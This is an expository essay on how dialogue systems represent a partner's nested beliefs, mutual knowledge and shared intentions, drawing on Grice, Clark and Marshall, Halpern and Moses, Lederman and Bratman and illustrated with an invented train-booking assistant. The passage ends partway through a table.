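# Modelling a conversational partner's beliefs: shared intention and the agent model in language-understanding systems

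## What an understander must represent about its partner

An *understander* is any person or program that interprets what a speaker says, and its partner is whoever it is talking with. To follow a conversation, an understander must keep track of the subject and of what its partner believes about it, wants, and intends to do. People do this so easily that they rarely notice it. A program needs some explicit or learned way of doing it, and researchers in artificial intelligence have tried several since the late 1970s. The problem also concerns philosophers of language, because "what we both believe" and "what we intend to do together" are much harder to define than they look.

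### The train case

In an invented example, the train case, Ana has a noon meeting in Leeds and plans the trip with an assistant, a program that can look up timetables and buy tickets. They settle on the 9:00 train. Later the assistant receives a notice that the operator has cancelled the train, but Ana does not see the notice.

The assistant now believes that the train will not run. It also believes that Ana believes it will, since she has heard nothing to the contrary. These beliefs are consistent because the second is about what Ana believes, not about whether the train will run. A belief about a belief is a *nested belief*. The nesting goes a level deeper here, since the assistant also believes that Ana believes that the assistant, too, expects the 9:00 to run. The two agreed on the 9:00, both know that they did, and each knows that the other knows. They still share this knowledge after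 the notice, but they no longer share the belief that the train will run, and Ana has no way of knowing that.

Suppose Ana writes that evening to ask which platform the 9:00 leaves from. If the assistant consulted only its own beliefs, it would find no such train and might reply that there is no platform, which is true but would confuse her. If it consulted only Ana's beliefs, it would give her the usual platform number. To reply usefully, it has to compare the two and notice that she doesn't know the train is cancelled. It ought to write to her about the cancellation before she asks, but without a record of what she believes, it cannot tell whether she already knows.

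The deeper nesting matters if the assistant stays silent. Ana thinks the assistant expects the train to run and would have told her if it thought otherwise, so she will take its silence as confirmation. To work out that its silence will mislead her, the assistant has to represent what Ana believes about the assistant itself.

A program can also easily confuse beliefs about a person with that person's own beliefs. The computer scientists Wilks and Bien (1983) separate the two in *Beliefs, Points of View, and Multiple Environments*. For example, "Smith is 45" is a belief about Smith, whereas "vitamin C cures colds" may be one of Smith's own beliefs. Both tell us something about Smith in a loose sense, so a program may well want to keep them in one record, but it must mark whose belief each one is. The system might record that their imaginary character Frank is an alcoholic, while Frank considers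 himself merely a social drinker. Wilks and Bien draw a line across the record, with Frank's own beliefs above it and beliefs about him below.

Some entries are hard to sort. If Frank dislikes someone, he presumably believes that he does, so an entry below the line generates one above it. The system also assumes Frank believes that he has two hands, although he has never said so. In Ana's record, the expiry of her railcard last week would go below the line, and her belief that the 9:00 will run would go above it. The railcard entry doesn't show whether she has noticed that the card expired.

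### Belief, goal and intention

A *belief* is something an agent takes to be true, whether or not it is. A *goal* is a state of affairs the agent has chosen to pursue, so not every desire is a goal. Ana may want to be in Leeds by noon and also want to spend the morning in bed, but she has chosen Leeds, so being there by noon is her goal. An *intention* is a commitment to act in a certain way, such as Ana's commitment to take the 9:00.

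The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions are elements of partial plans, not just desires that outweigh competing desires. Alonso (2024), explaining this theory in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, writes that a desire "settles nothing". You can want to see the new Scorsese film all evening, believe that the local cinema is showing it, and still stay at home without anything having gone wrong with your desire. If you had *intended* to see it, and kept the intention, you would normally at least have tried to go. Before acting, someone who intends an end also looks for means to it and stops asking whether to pursue it. Intentions also have to be consistent with one another in a way that desires do not. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) gives the example of wanting to play basketball today and wanting to finish a paper today,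 while knowing that he cannot do both. It would be irrational for him to intend both, though not to want both.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argues that people form intentions in advance, instead of deciding everything when the moment comes, because deliberation takes time and because they need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. Once Ana has settled on the 9:00 train, she can work out how to get to the station and turn down a 9:15 phone call that would need her at her desk. None of this would work if she reopened the question every hour. Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable, open to revision whenever the agent's view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison obscures the pressure to keep intentions stable. If Ana hears of a slightly cheaper train at 9:20, she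 may reasonably not bother to reconsider, even if reconsidering would have changed her mind. But if she comes to believe that she cannot take the 9:00, she has to reconsider, because she can't rationally intend to do what she believes she cannot do.

Philosophers still dispute how much of this reason requires. The most radical objection reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) comes from Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, who argue that the special demands for consistency and for matching means to ends are a myth, and that only the ordinary reasons for acting one way or another remain. An understander can probably ignore this dispute, because it needs the theory only to predict what its partner will do, and the predictions hold if people who intend things mostly do act consistently and match means to ends.

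In the train case, if the assistant believes only that Ana wants to catch the 9:00, it has little reason to expect her on the platform. If it believes she intends to catch it, it can expect her to be there, and to have booked the taxi and turned down the phone call. The cancellation gives the assistant a reason to drop the plan, but Ana still intends to catch the train because her own beliefs haven't changed. If the assistant revised its model of Ana's intentions whenever its own beliefs changed, it would stop expecting her at the station just when it most needed to warn her.

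Logicians have a compact way of writing all this down. In the notation of Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, BEL stands for belief, GOAL for goals and MB for *mutual belief*, the condition in which both parties believe something, believe that the other believes it, and so on without limit. Strictly, a BEL formula means that something *follows from* the agent's beliefs, which is a heavy idealisation: it credits the agent with every logical consequence of what it believes, including those it has never thought of. Intention has no basic symbol of its own, because Cohen and Levesque build it out of goals and commitment. With *s* for the assistant, *a* for Ana and *r* for "the 9:00 will run", the train case looks like this:

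| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| (BEL s not-r) | The assistant believes that the 9:00 will not run. |
| (BEL s (BEL a r)) | The assistant believes that Ana believes it will run. |
| (BEL s (BEL a (BEL s r))) | The assistant believes that Ana believes that the assistant believes it will run. |
| (GOAL a "Ana is in Leeds by noon") | Ana's goal is to be in Leeds by noon. |
| (MB s a "we settled on the 9:00") | The assistant and Ana mutually believe that they settled on the 9:00. |

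If a program removed the operators and kept only their contents in a single list, the list would contain both *r* and its negation, with no record of who believed which.

### Two meanings of "agent model"

The phrase "agent model" has two easily confused uses in this literature. Builders of dialogue systems often use it to mean the system's own mental architecture, that is, the parts of the program that serve as beliefs, desires and intentions, and the way they interact. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) specified such an architecture for an agent with limited time and computing power, whose existing plans restrict how much further reasoning it must do. Traum's *Conversational Agency* describes a simplified version, in which perception feeds the agent's beliefs, deliberation weighs desires in light of those beliefs, and the resulting intentions lead to action.

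Traum found this picture too limited when building the dialogue manager of TRAINS-93, a system that conversed with its users in ordinary language. The picture contains only one agent and a world. A conversation has at least two agents, so the system also needs a model of its partner, covering what the partner believes and what the system would like the partner to do. People also call this an agent model. In this sense, which is the one that matters for understanding a speaker, an *agent model* is an understander's representation of an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, usually those of its conversational partner. For example, the assistant's belief that Ana intends to travel is part of its agent model of Ana, while its own intention to buy a ticket is part of its architecture.

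The system's picture of its partner is among its own beliefs, which raises the question of whether a program can have beliefs at all. Traum follows the computer scientist John McCarthy, for whom it makes sense to ascribe beliefs and intentions to a machine when doing so describes how it works compactly and clearly. This undemanding standard is enough for describing what such a system stores and how it uses that information.

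### Frank and the martini

Wilks and Bien begin with a short dialogue that illustrates why understanding a sentence, and not just replying to it tactfully, requires a picture of the speaker's mind. A user tells a system that Frank is coming tomorrow. The system answers that perhaps it should leave, and when the user asks why, it explains that, coming from this user, the remark is a warning. The user asks whether Frank dislikes the system. The system replies that it doesn't know, but that the user thinks he does, and that this is what matters now.

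To recognize the remark about Frank as a warning, the system has to use its model of what the user thinks Frank thinks of the system. In that model, the user believes that Frank dislikes the system. Combined with a commonsense rule, roughly that you leave when you hear that someone who dislikes you is on the way, this belief yields the suggestion to leave. To answer the direct question about Frank, the system instead checks its own beliefs about Frank's attitude and finds none. It can therefore interpret the remark correctly as a warning and still answer that it doesn't know whether Frank dislikes it. A system with a single entry for "Frank's attitude to me" could not do both, because it would either miss the warning or report the user's opinion as a fact about Frank.

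Wilks and Bien invented this conversation to work out what a program would need, and they were still programming their design when they published it. But as an argument about what the understander must keep separate, the dialogue does not depend on whether their method works.

Their other example, which they admit is "a somewhat labored story", comes from the philosopher Keith Donnellan and concerns how a speaker chooses a description. A man at a cocktail party wants to know the name of a woman across the room who is holding a glass of colourless liquid with an olive in it. He knows she is a teetotaller, so he knows the drink isn't a martini. Still, he asks the person next to him who the lady drinking the martini is. "The lady drinking water" would fit his own beliefs, but he guesses that his neighbour knows her name and doesn't know that she never drinks. He therefore picks a description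 that he believes is false but expects his neighbour to believe.

Suppose instead that the neighbour knows she is a teetotaller. If he checks the description against his own beliefs, he will either find that it fits nobody or wrongly name another guest who really is drinking a martini. To answer correctly, he has to consider how the glass would look to someone who didn't know she was a teetotaller, or who assumed that *he* didn't know. The assistant is in much the same position when Ana mentions "my train", because it has to identify the train she means even though no such train will run.

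A hearer can understand some speech without an agent model. Wilks and Bien point out that nobody at a mathematics lecture normally asks why the lecturer is telling them this piece of algebra, and a listener there can get by with no representation of the speaker. A hearer needs an agent model when speaker and hearer may believe different things, or when the hearer also has to grasp why the speaker is saying something.

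### Where the question came from

The idea that understanding a speaker involves recognising an intention goes back to Paul Grice. In "Meaning" (1957), he proposed that to mean something by an utterance is to intend to produce some effect in the hearer, such as a belief, by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. This account already involves nesting, because the speaker has an intention about the hearer's mind and the hearer has to work out what it is. J. L. Austin, in lectures published in 1962, added the view that speaking is a way of acting, so that requests and promises are things people do with words.

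Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen, at the University of Toronto, brought these ideas into computing around 1980. If utterances are actions, a program can plan them like any other action, by searching for one whose effects serve its goal and whose preconditions it can meet. Unlike those of other actions, the preconditions and effects of utterances are largely states of people's minds. Wilks and Bien credited the Toronto group with bringing the speaker's knowledge of the hearer into work on language understanding. They also complained that, apart from Bien's own earlier work, researchers had completely neglected the beliefs of people whom a text merely mentions, so they included such a person, Frank, in their dialogue.

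Traum reproduces Allen's 1983 definition of a request. An utterance is a request if it makes the speaker and hearer mutually believe that the speaker wants the hearer to do something; its further effect is that the hearer wants to do it. "Please make orange juice" is a request, and "We need to make orange juice" can be one too if it produces the same mutual belief, so grammatical form doesn't determine whether an utterance is a request. It is not enough for the hearer to find out what the speaker wants. If the assistant found a private note in which Ana wished that it would book her a seat, it would know what she wanted, but she would not yet have asked for anything.

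## When a belief is shared and not merely held by both

In a variant of the train case, both Ana and the assistant find out about the cancellation, Ana from the operator's website and the assistant from the notice it receives. Both now believe that the 9:00 will not run, but they do not share this belief, because each thinks the other still expects the train to run. Each therefore starts writing the other a warning.

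Adding nested beliefs fixes this case, because neither would write the warning if each also believed that the other had heard. Other cases need a further level, and no fixed number of levels is enough for all of them.

### The film at the Roxy

The psychologists Clark and Marshall, in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, illustrate the point with a Marx Brothers festival at the Roxy, a cinema that shows a different film each night. Ann asks Bob whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight, meaning *Monkey Business*. Her question works only if Bob can tell which film she means. In each version that follows, Ann and Bob have read the early edition of the newspaper together and discussed its listing, *A Day at the Races*. The late edition corrects the listing to *Monkey Business*.

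Suppose only Ann sees the late edition. She knows which film is on, but Bob will think of *A Day at the Races*. So she also needs to know that Bob knows about the change.

Suppose instead that Bob sees the late edition and circles the correction in red pen. Ann later sees his circle and realises that he can't know she has seen it. She knows which film is on, and she knows that he knows. But Bob thinks she still expects *A Day at the Races*, so he will probably think she is asking about that one. She also needs to know that Bob knows that she knows.

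Now suppose Ann marks the correction in blue pencil and later, without Bob noticing, watches him pick up the paper and see her mark. Bob now knows that she knows about the correction, and she knows that he knows this. But he doesn't know that she saw him reading. As far as he can tell, she thinks he still believes the early listing and would expect him to interpret "the movie showing tonight" by that listing. He may therefore conclude that she means *A Day at the Races*, even though both of them know it isn't showing.

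In the next version, Bob circles the correction, Ann notices the circle, and Bob sees her notice it. Ann sees in a mirror that he is watching, but he doesn't realise that she has seen him. Ann now knows that Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob knows which film is on, but Bob still doesn't know that she knows this.

Whatever Ann has to know for her question to work, Bob has to know the matching thing about her, and she has to know that he does. A storyteller can always add one more unnoticed glance to build a case in which every level of knowledge so far holds and the next one fails.

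Bob is very unlikely to pick the wrong film in the mirror version, since he knows what is showing, knows that Ann knows, and knows that she knows he does. Clark and Marshall concede that once four levels hold, the rest very probably hold too. But even then Ann and Bob lack something they would have had at once if they had read the correction together.

### Three definitions

One way to define what is missing is as an infinite list of conditions. Ann and Bob *mutually know* that *p* if each knows *p*, each knows that the other knows *p*, each knows that the other knows that they themselves know *p*, and so on. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses a compact notation for this. E*p* means that everyone in the group knows *p*, E²*p* means that everyone knows that E*p*, and C*p*, *common knowledge*, means that E*p*, E²*p*, E³*p* and all the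 rest are true. Mutual belief is defined the same way, with "believes" in place of "knows", but unlike mutual knowledge it can be false. The terms vary, and some writers use "mutual knowledge" only for a finite number of levels.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman replaced the list with a single statement that refers to itself. Let *q* be the statement "Ann and Bob know that *p* and that *q*". If *q* is true, both know *p* and both know *q*. Since *q* implies that both know *p*, both also know that both know *p*. Repeating the step yields every item on the list. Logicians call this a *fixed point* because replacing *q* with its definition leaves the state unchanged. Clark and Marshall compare it to a photograph of Ann and Bob looking at a piece of evidence and at the photograph itself.

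David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), started from the circumstances instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits Lewis with the first full philosophical analysis of the notion. In Clark and Marshall's adaptation, Ann and Bob mutually know *p* if some state of affairs G meets three conditions:

1. Ann and Bob both have reason to believe that G holds.
2. G indicates to both of them that each has reason to believe that G holds.
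3. G indicates to both of them that *p*.

A power cut is a good example of such a G. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, imagines two Californians in a room when the lights go out. Each notices, and each can tell that the other must have noticed too. If they both already took it for granted that the clocks stop when the power fails, they now share the belief that the clocks have stopped, although neither has spoken.

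The reasoning from G to the list also assumes that the people involved share standards of reasoning, as Bozdag and Roy (2025) state explicitly in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*. G gives Ann reason to believe *p* and reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe G. Since she expects him to draw the conclusions she draws, she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe *p*. He can reason the same way about her, she can take that into account, and the process can continue indefinitely.

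The three definitions are related but not equivalent. The fixed point always implies the list, but the list implies the fixed point only if someone who believes each item separately also believes all of them together. The standard logics of belief assume this, so the two definitions coincide there, but a more realistic believer might believe each item without believing them all together. Lewis's conditions yield something weaker than either, an endless series of *reasons* to believe, which become actual beliefs only as far as people draw the conclusions available to them. His account describes what could put two people in the state that the list and the fixed point define.

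### Inferring it from co-presence

If Ann had to check every item on the list before speaking, she would never ask her question, because the list is endless and each check takes some time. Yet people produce phrases like "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight" within seconds. Clark and Marshall call this the mutual knowledge paradox.

Ann could stop after three or four levels and accept an occasional misunderstanding. Clark and Marshall found that people seemed to reason roughly like this in complicated scenarios like the newspaper one, but they doubt that people normally do. They write that anything beyond the fourth level can be "obliterated by one glass of decent sherry". In one study they cite, fewer than a third of twelve-year-olds could deal with a thought about another person's thought about their own, yet much younger children often use such phrases correctly. This comparison is weaker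 than it looks, because the study required children to talk explicitly about thoughts, which they don't need to do to use a phrase correctly.

Their better argument concerns evidence. Ann does not already believe that Bob knows that she knows about the film, so she would have to infer it. The best evidence she could have is that they looked at the correction together. But that evidence supports every other level equally well, so she has no reason to go through the levels one at a time. She can look for a suitable G and conclude directly that the film is mutually known.

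Clark and Marshall's main example of a suitable G is *co-presence*, in which the speaker, the hearer and the object are openly present together. For example, Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it. Ann has to assume that they are looking at the same time, that Bob is paying attention, and that he is rational enough to reason as she does. She has to make more assumptions when the evidence is weaker.

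| Ground | Example | What Ann must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Physical co-presence | A candle that both are looking at | They look at the same time, and Bob is attentive and rational |
| Linguistic co-presence | "The candle", after Ann has said she bought one | The same, and that Bob understood her and remembers it |
| Indirect co-presence | "The wick", after Ann has mentioned the candle | The same, and that both know candles have wicks |
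| Community membership | George Washington, between two educated Americans | Both belong to the community, and everyone in it knows of Washington |

Membership in the same community can make a belief shared only if that membership is itself mutually known. Ann may know that she and Bob both belong to Stanford University, but if Bob doesn't know that Ann belongs, he could easily misunderstand her when she says "the library".

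Ana and the assistant rely on linguistic co-presence when they settle on the 9:00. The assistant has weaker evidence than Ann has at the table, because it cannot see whether Ana is looking at the screen. If it mentions the cancellation while she is away, the message is available to both of them, but the assistant has no grounds yet to assume that she has paid attention to it.

An old puzzle shows how much it matters that information is shared openly. In the version Halpern and Moses discuss, each child in a group can see mud on the others' foreheads but not on their own. Suppose only Alice and Bob are muddy. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that they are. The first time, everyone answers no. The second time, Alice and Bob both answer yes, because each realises that the other would have answered yes the first time if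 they had seen no mud on anyone else.

Alice and Bob both knew before the announcement that at least one child was muddy. But Alice did not know whether she was muddy herself, so she could not be sure that Bob knew this too. Without the announcement, neither could have worked out whether they were muddy. If the father had secretly told each child the same thing, it would not have helped.

### What one party can store

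All three definitions describe Ann and Bob from the viewpoint of someone with access to both minds, which neither of them has. Clark and Marshall point out that Ann needs only the half of the list that begins with "Ann knows", and that this half amounts to the single statement that Ann knows she and Bob mutually know *p*. They call this a *one-sided* definition. The change matters little for knowledge, because whatever Ann knows is true, but it matters a lot for belief, because she can wrongly believe that she and Bob mutually believe something.

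Likewise, the assistant can store only its own belief that it and Ana mutually believe the 9:00 will run. In the notation of the train case, this is (BEL s (MB s a r)), not (MB s a r). Before the cancellation, Ana held the matching belief. When the notice arrived, the assistant gave up its belief but Ana kept hers, which the assistant can record as (BEL s (BEL a (MB s a r))). From that single entry it can derive that Ana expects the train to run, that she thinks the assistant expects it too, and any deeper level it needs. Clark and Marshall saw that human memory can likewise replace an endless series with one entry and a rule for expanding it.

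In Stalnaker's idealised logic, where believers are consistent and know what they do and do not believe, something is common belief exactly when each member of the group believes that it is. So if Ana and the assistant disagree about what they mutually believe, at least one of them has a false belief. The logic also allows someone who does not take *p* to be common belief to think that the partner does. When an understander changes its own mind, it therefore has to keep the entry as something the partner still takes to be shared, rather than simply delete it from its record of what is shared.

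### Common ground

Stalnaker uses common belief only as a simple model of *common ground*, which is what people in a conversation together take for granted for its purposes. The two often coincide, but people can take something for granted without believing it. They may adopt an assumption to see where it leads, or keep up what both know is a pretence. In Stalnaker's fuller definition, *p* is common ground if everyone accepts *p* for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. To accept *p* is to treat it as true for some purpose, which is broader than agreeing to a claim someone has made.

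Donnellan's party guests show how common ground differs from mutual belief. Suppose the man and his neighbour both know that the woman is drinking water, and each knows the other knows. They might still call her "the lady drinking the martini", perhaps as a joke. It is then common ground that she has a martini, although neither believes it. Similarly, Ana might ask the assistant whether she would still make her meeting if the 9:00 arrived an hour late. For the next few messages, they both assume it will be late. A program that stored this assumption as a mutual belief might tell her colleagues in Leeds that she was running late.

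A speaker can also add to the common ground by talking as if something were already in it. In another of Stalnaker's examples, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob may not have known that she has a sister. But both know that people normally talk this way only when they take the sister's existence for granted, so it is immediately clear to both that Alice does. If Bob has no reason to doubt that she would know, he comes to believe that she has a sister too. In this case the common ground grows because beliefs change, and it still matches what they both believe.

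### Messages that may be lost

Co-presence is hard to reproduce by sending messages. The standard illustration is the *coordinated attack problem*, which Gray posed in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will be destroyed. The generals have no plan yet, and they can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

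General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A will not risk attacking. B realises this and sends an acknowledgement. If it arrives, A knows that B has the plan, but B cannot tell whether it has arrived, so B hesitates too. Each delivery adds one level of nested knowledge, but another level is always missing.

No cleverer exchange of messages would help. Suppose some exchange did lead both generals to attack, and take the shortest one that does. The general who sends the last message cannot tell whether it arrives, and so must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the message is lost, because otherwise the sender would attack alone. The last message is therefore unnecessary, so the exchange was not the shortest. The only exception is an exchange with no messages, in which the generals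 would attack without having communicated.

Halpern and Moses show more generally that messages cannot create common knowledge when delivery is not guaranteed, however many arrive. As taught in a University of Washington course, the theorem is that anything that is ever common knowledge in such a system was common knowledge from the start.

The result is strict because the generals must act together and neither will accept any risk of acting alone. If Ana gets a message about the cancellation and replies "thanks", she can't be sure that her reply has arrived, but that matters little. The assistant needed her to know about the train, and her reply is good evidence that she does, even though it doesn't make the cancellation common knowledge in the strict sense. Halpern and Moses define weaker states that messages can bring about, suited to actions that have to happen eventually or within a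 set time of one another. They also say that it is safe to proceed as if something were common knowledge when strictly it isn't, roughly as long as the parties will never come across anything that contradicts the assumption.

### Acting together at different times

Much of the literature on teamwork treated common belief as a requirement for acting together, and Bratman's account of shared intention also includes a common-knowledge condition. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, argue that requiring common belief is not quite right. Their counterexample also involves generals. General Y finds an enemy camp, but her forces are too weak to attack it, and she must move on before General Z arrives at noon the next day. As her training recommends, she lays traps to block the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning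 she receives a false report that Z has been captured, and she gives up hope. Z arrives at noon, hears about the traps and attacks, and the traps stop the retreat.

The two generals defeated the enemy jointly, but they never had common belief about what they were doing. Before noon Z didn't know that the enemy was there, and from 11:30 Y believed that Z would never come. But each general had the right beliefs when he acted. Y laid the traps believing that Z would attack, and Z attacked believing that Y had laid them expecting him to attack.

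Friedenberg and Halpern define two variants of common belief that allow for this. They differ from the standard notion only in when each person's belief counts.

| Notion | "Everyone in the group believes *p*" means |
|---|---|
| Common belief | Each member believes *p* now |
| Time-stamped common belief | Each member believes *p* at a time assigned to that member, such as noon for Z |
| Action-stamped common belief | Each member believes *p* at every moment when that member is acting on the group's plan |

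In each case, the common version is built by repetition: everyone believes *p* in the relevant sense, everyone believes in that sense that everyone does, and so on. The action-stamped notion can cover a general who lays traps first in the south and later in the west, but the time-stamped notion cannot, because it gives each member only one moment.

They then prove that action-stamped common belief is necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour, provided that joint behaviour requires members to believe, whenever they act on the plan, that everyone will do their part whenever they are supposed to. This requirement excludes two bank robbers who, without knowing of each other, choose the same day and each disable the half of the alarm system that the other has overlooked.

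The proof starts from the fact that if the requirement holds in every situation the model allows, it also holds in every situation that an acting member considers possible. That member therefore believes that the others, when they act, believe that everyone will do their part, and the same reasoning applies at every further level. Conversely, the lowest level of action-stamped common belief is the requirement itself. The theorem is therefore only as convincing as the requirement, and Friedenberg and Halpern accept that people can cooperate more loosely, without being sure that everyone else will play their part. They also leave open what members must believe about one another's intentions, as opposed to their actions.

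A rescue example shows the practical difference. A team enters a collapsed building and braces the roof so that a robot can dismantle it, expecting the robot within two to three hours. It arrives after nearly eight. By then the rescuers may have given up on it, so a robot that required common belief would not start, and everyone would have to wait a week for heavy machinery. A robot that required only action-stamped common belief would begin, because the rescuers had the right beliefs when they braced the roof. Action-stamped common belief doesn't solve the coordinated attack problem, where the generals must act simultaneously and still need ordinary common belief. Y's plan also depended on a soldier she could trust to deliver the message.

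### Whether anyone has common knowledge

Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, sees little force in the familiar objection to the endless list that finite minds cannot hold infinitely many beliefs. Anyone who knows that there are no unicorns also knows that there is not exactly one, not exactly two, and so on for every number. Lederman's own argument applies even to ideal reasoners.

Roman and Columba are such reasoners, competing on a game show. They can see each other's faces and the middle of the stage. The hosts show them a toy sailboat there with a mast 100 cm tall, then replace it with another boat. If the new mast is taller and both press their buttons, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone, or presses when the new mast is not taller, pays $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall. The fact that it is taller than 100 cm is surely out in the open between them, if any fact ever is between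 two people.

But objects look slightly different to different people. Lederman supposes, in line with experiments on perception, that if the mast looks a certain height to one player, then for all that player knows, it looks 3 per cent shorter to the other. Say it looks 300 cm tall to Roman. Then for all he knows, it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. He also knows that if it does, then for all *she* knows, it looks about 282 cm tall to him. After 37 such steps the figure is 300 × 0.97³⁷, or roughly 97 cm. One more step goes from how tall the mast looks to how tall it is, so at the 38th level of nesting the players do not know that the mast is taller than 100 cm, and they therefore don't have common knowledge of it.

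Lederman extends the argument from heights to shapes, colours and sounds, and concludes that the players do not even have common knowledge that they are looking at a boat. A similar argument applies to belief. The argument requires the players to have public information about how much perception varies between them, and Lederman concedes that ordinary people seldom have this. It therefore does not prove that nobody ever has common knowledge, but it undermines the main reason for thinking that people have it, which was that nothing seemed to prevent it in plain cases like this one.

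Bozdag and Roy accept Lederman's conclusion about the endless list and then turn to Lewis's account. Roman cannot rule out that the mast is 291 cm tall, but this gives him no reason to believe that it is. The chain that runs down to 97 cm consists entirely of possibilities that the players cannot rule out. The scene in front of them gives each a reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm, a reason to believe that the other has such a reason, and so on at every level. These reasons are consistent with those possibilities, so the height can be public in Lewis's sense without being common knowledge. Bozdag and Roy assume without argument that the shared scene meets Lewis's conditions, but the assumption is easy to grant in a case this plain.

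*Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) concedes that ordinary people may lack common knowledge, but keeps the theories that rely on it by treating them as theories about ideally rational people, who differ from us in kind. Read this way, the theories no longer predict what we will do, so they are of little use to anyone building a program that talks to people.

Lederman also explains why the players should press their buttons anyway. Roman needs only to know that Columba will press hers, and he can know this from experience, much as people know that a stranger coming towards them on the pavement will step aside. The argument also does not affect theories that require fewer than 37 levels, on these figures. Taylor and Carletta (1994), in *Limiting nested beliefs in cooperative dialogue*, hold that three explicit levels are enough for cooperative conversation. If Lederman is right, an assistant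 that marks the 9:00 as mutually believed is strictly speaking mistaken, but it will go wrong in practice only if it keeps the mark after Ana has given it reason to think she believes something else.

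## Bratman's account of shared intention

In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) asks what two friends walking together down Fifth Avenue have that a stranger who happens to walk beside them at the same pace lacks. All three take care not to collide, and each can see that the others are doing the same, but only the friends are walking together. Bratman adapts this contrast from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert.

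Common knowledge is not enough for a shared intention, since it is obvious to all three that they are walking side by side. Nor is it enough that each does what suits them best given what the others are doing, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Bratman imagines a stranger who would like to stop one of the walkers but sees that he can't, so he settles for keeping pace. The stranger expects them to go down the street side by side but doesn't intend it. He need not be disposed to help the other walker, and he would get in the way if he found that he could.

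Bratman answers that the friends share an intention to walk together. He concedes that this explains little until we know what a shared intention is, so he starts with what shared intentions do. They coordinate people's actions and further planning, and they provide a framework for bargaining over the details. If two people share an intention to cook dinner, for example, each brings what the other lacks, they prepare the ingredients in the right order, and they argue about the menu on the assumption that they will cook it together. Bratman then looks for ordinary attitudes of individuals that would together do these jobs.

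If Bratman's account succeeds, shared intention requires neither a group mind nor a special kind of mental state. That would be convenient for anyone designing an agent model, because the model already has to contain beliefs and intentions, and some of these would just have to be about the partner's intentions.

### The conditions of 1993

Butterfill (2012), in *Joint Action and Development*, quotes the conditions that Bratman gave in his article "Shared Intention" (1993). Let J stand for any joint activity, such as walking down the street. You and I share an intention that we J if:

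1. I intend that we J, and you intend that we J.
2. Each of us intends that we J in accordance with and because of both these intentions, and sub-plans of them that mesh.
3. Conditions 1 and 2 are common knowledge between us.

When I intend *that we J*, the whole activity is one of my ends, not just my own part in it. I therefore have to look for means to it and avoid plans that would prevent it. If you need help with your part, I have some reason to give it, because your part is included in what I intend.

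Two people can both intend that they J without sharing an intention. In what Bratman calls the Mafia case, I intend that we go for a walk and plan to force you along, while you intend to do the same to me. Neither of us intends that the other's intention play any role. Condition 2 excludes the case by requiring the intentions to *interlock*, which means that each of us intends the walk to come about partly through the other's intention. The same condition excludes an example from Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), in which two people plan to travel to Boston together, each by throwing the other into the boot of the car.

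The problem also arises without force. Ludwig (2015), in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, imagines four people whose flats open onto one courtyard. Each is practising the national anthem for an audition and knows that the other three have chosen it too, but doesn't know that the others also know this. Each expects the others to sing at six with their windows open and intends that all four sing it together, by joining in. At six they all sing, but they don't sing together intentionally, because nobody's plan treats the others as knowing participants.

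Bratman also requires each participant to intend that their sub-plans *mesh*, meaning that it is possible to carry all of them out together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* shows why with an example. Suppose that you and I intend to paint the house together, each partly through the other's intention, but our sub-plans don't mesh because I plan to paint it green all over and you plan to paint it purple all over. We can share the intention before we choose a colour, but each of us must intend that our sub-plans will end up compatible. That intention gives us both a reason to negotiate. Without it, I might paint the house green while you were away, or, in another of Bratman's examples, trick you into taking the train to New York when you meant to drive.

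Our reasons don't have to match. You may want to paint because you dislike the present colour, and I may want to get rid of the mildew.

Bratman requires common knowledge because people who share an intention normally plan together how to carry it out. They can do this only if each can take the shared intention for granted when talking to the other.

### What the 2014 book adds

Bratman's book *Shared Agency* (2014) gives a longer list of conditions, many of which he developed in papers from 1997 on. In Ludwig's summary, each person must also believe that if both intentions persist, the two will J through them, and that each intention will persist only if the other does. This second belief must also be true, a condition that Bratman calls *persistence interdependence*. Finally, the shared intention must lead to the activity through *mutual responsiveness*, in which each person adjusts plans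 and actions to the other's in a way that keeps the joint activity on course. Two soldiers fighting to the death don't meet this condition, because although they respond closely to each other, they don't do so to achieve something both intend.

Interdependence can arise, for example, because the trip would be no fun alone, because each traveller needs the other's help to board the plane, or because they have exchanged promises. Whatever the reason, each can trust to some extent that the other will carry on if they do. This explains why the friends can plan around the walk, whereas someone who learned that the stranger intended to turn left at the next corner would have no reason to change course.

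The common-knowledge condition now covers all the conditions on shared intention, including itself. Harman's definition of mutual knowledge also refers to itself.

### What the assistant would have to represent

In the train case, let J be getting Ana to Leeds by noon. Suppose for now that a program can have intentions in the required sense. To recognise that it shares this intention with Ana, the assistant would need roughly the following in its agent model of her.

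| Condition | What the assistant represents about Ana |
|---|---|
| Intention | She intends that the two of them get her to Leeds by noon. |
| Interlocking | She intends this to happen partly through the assistant's own intention. |
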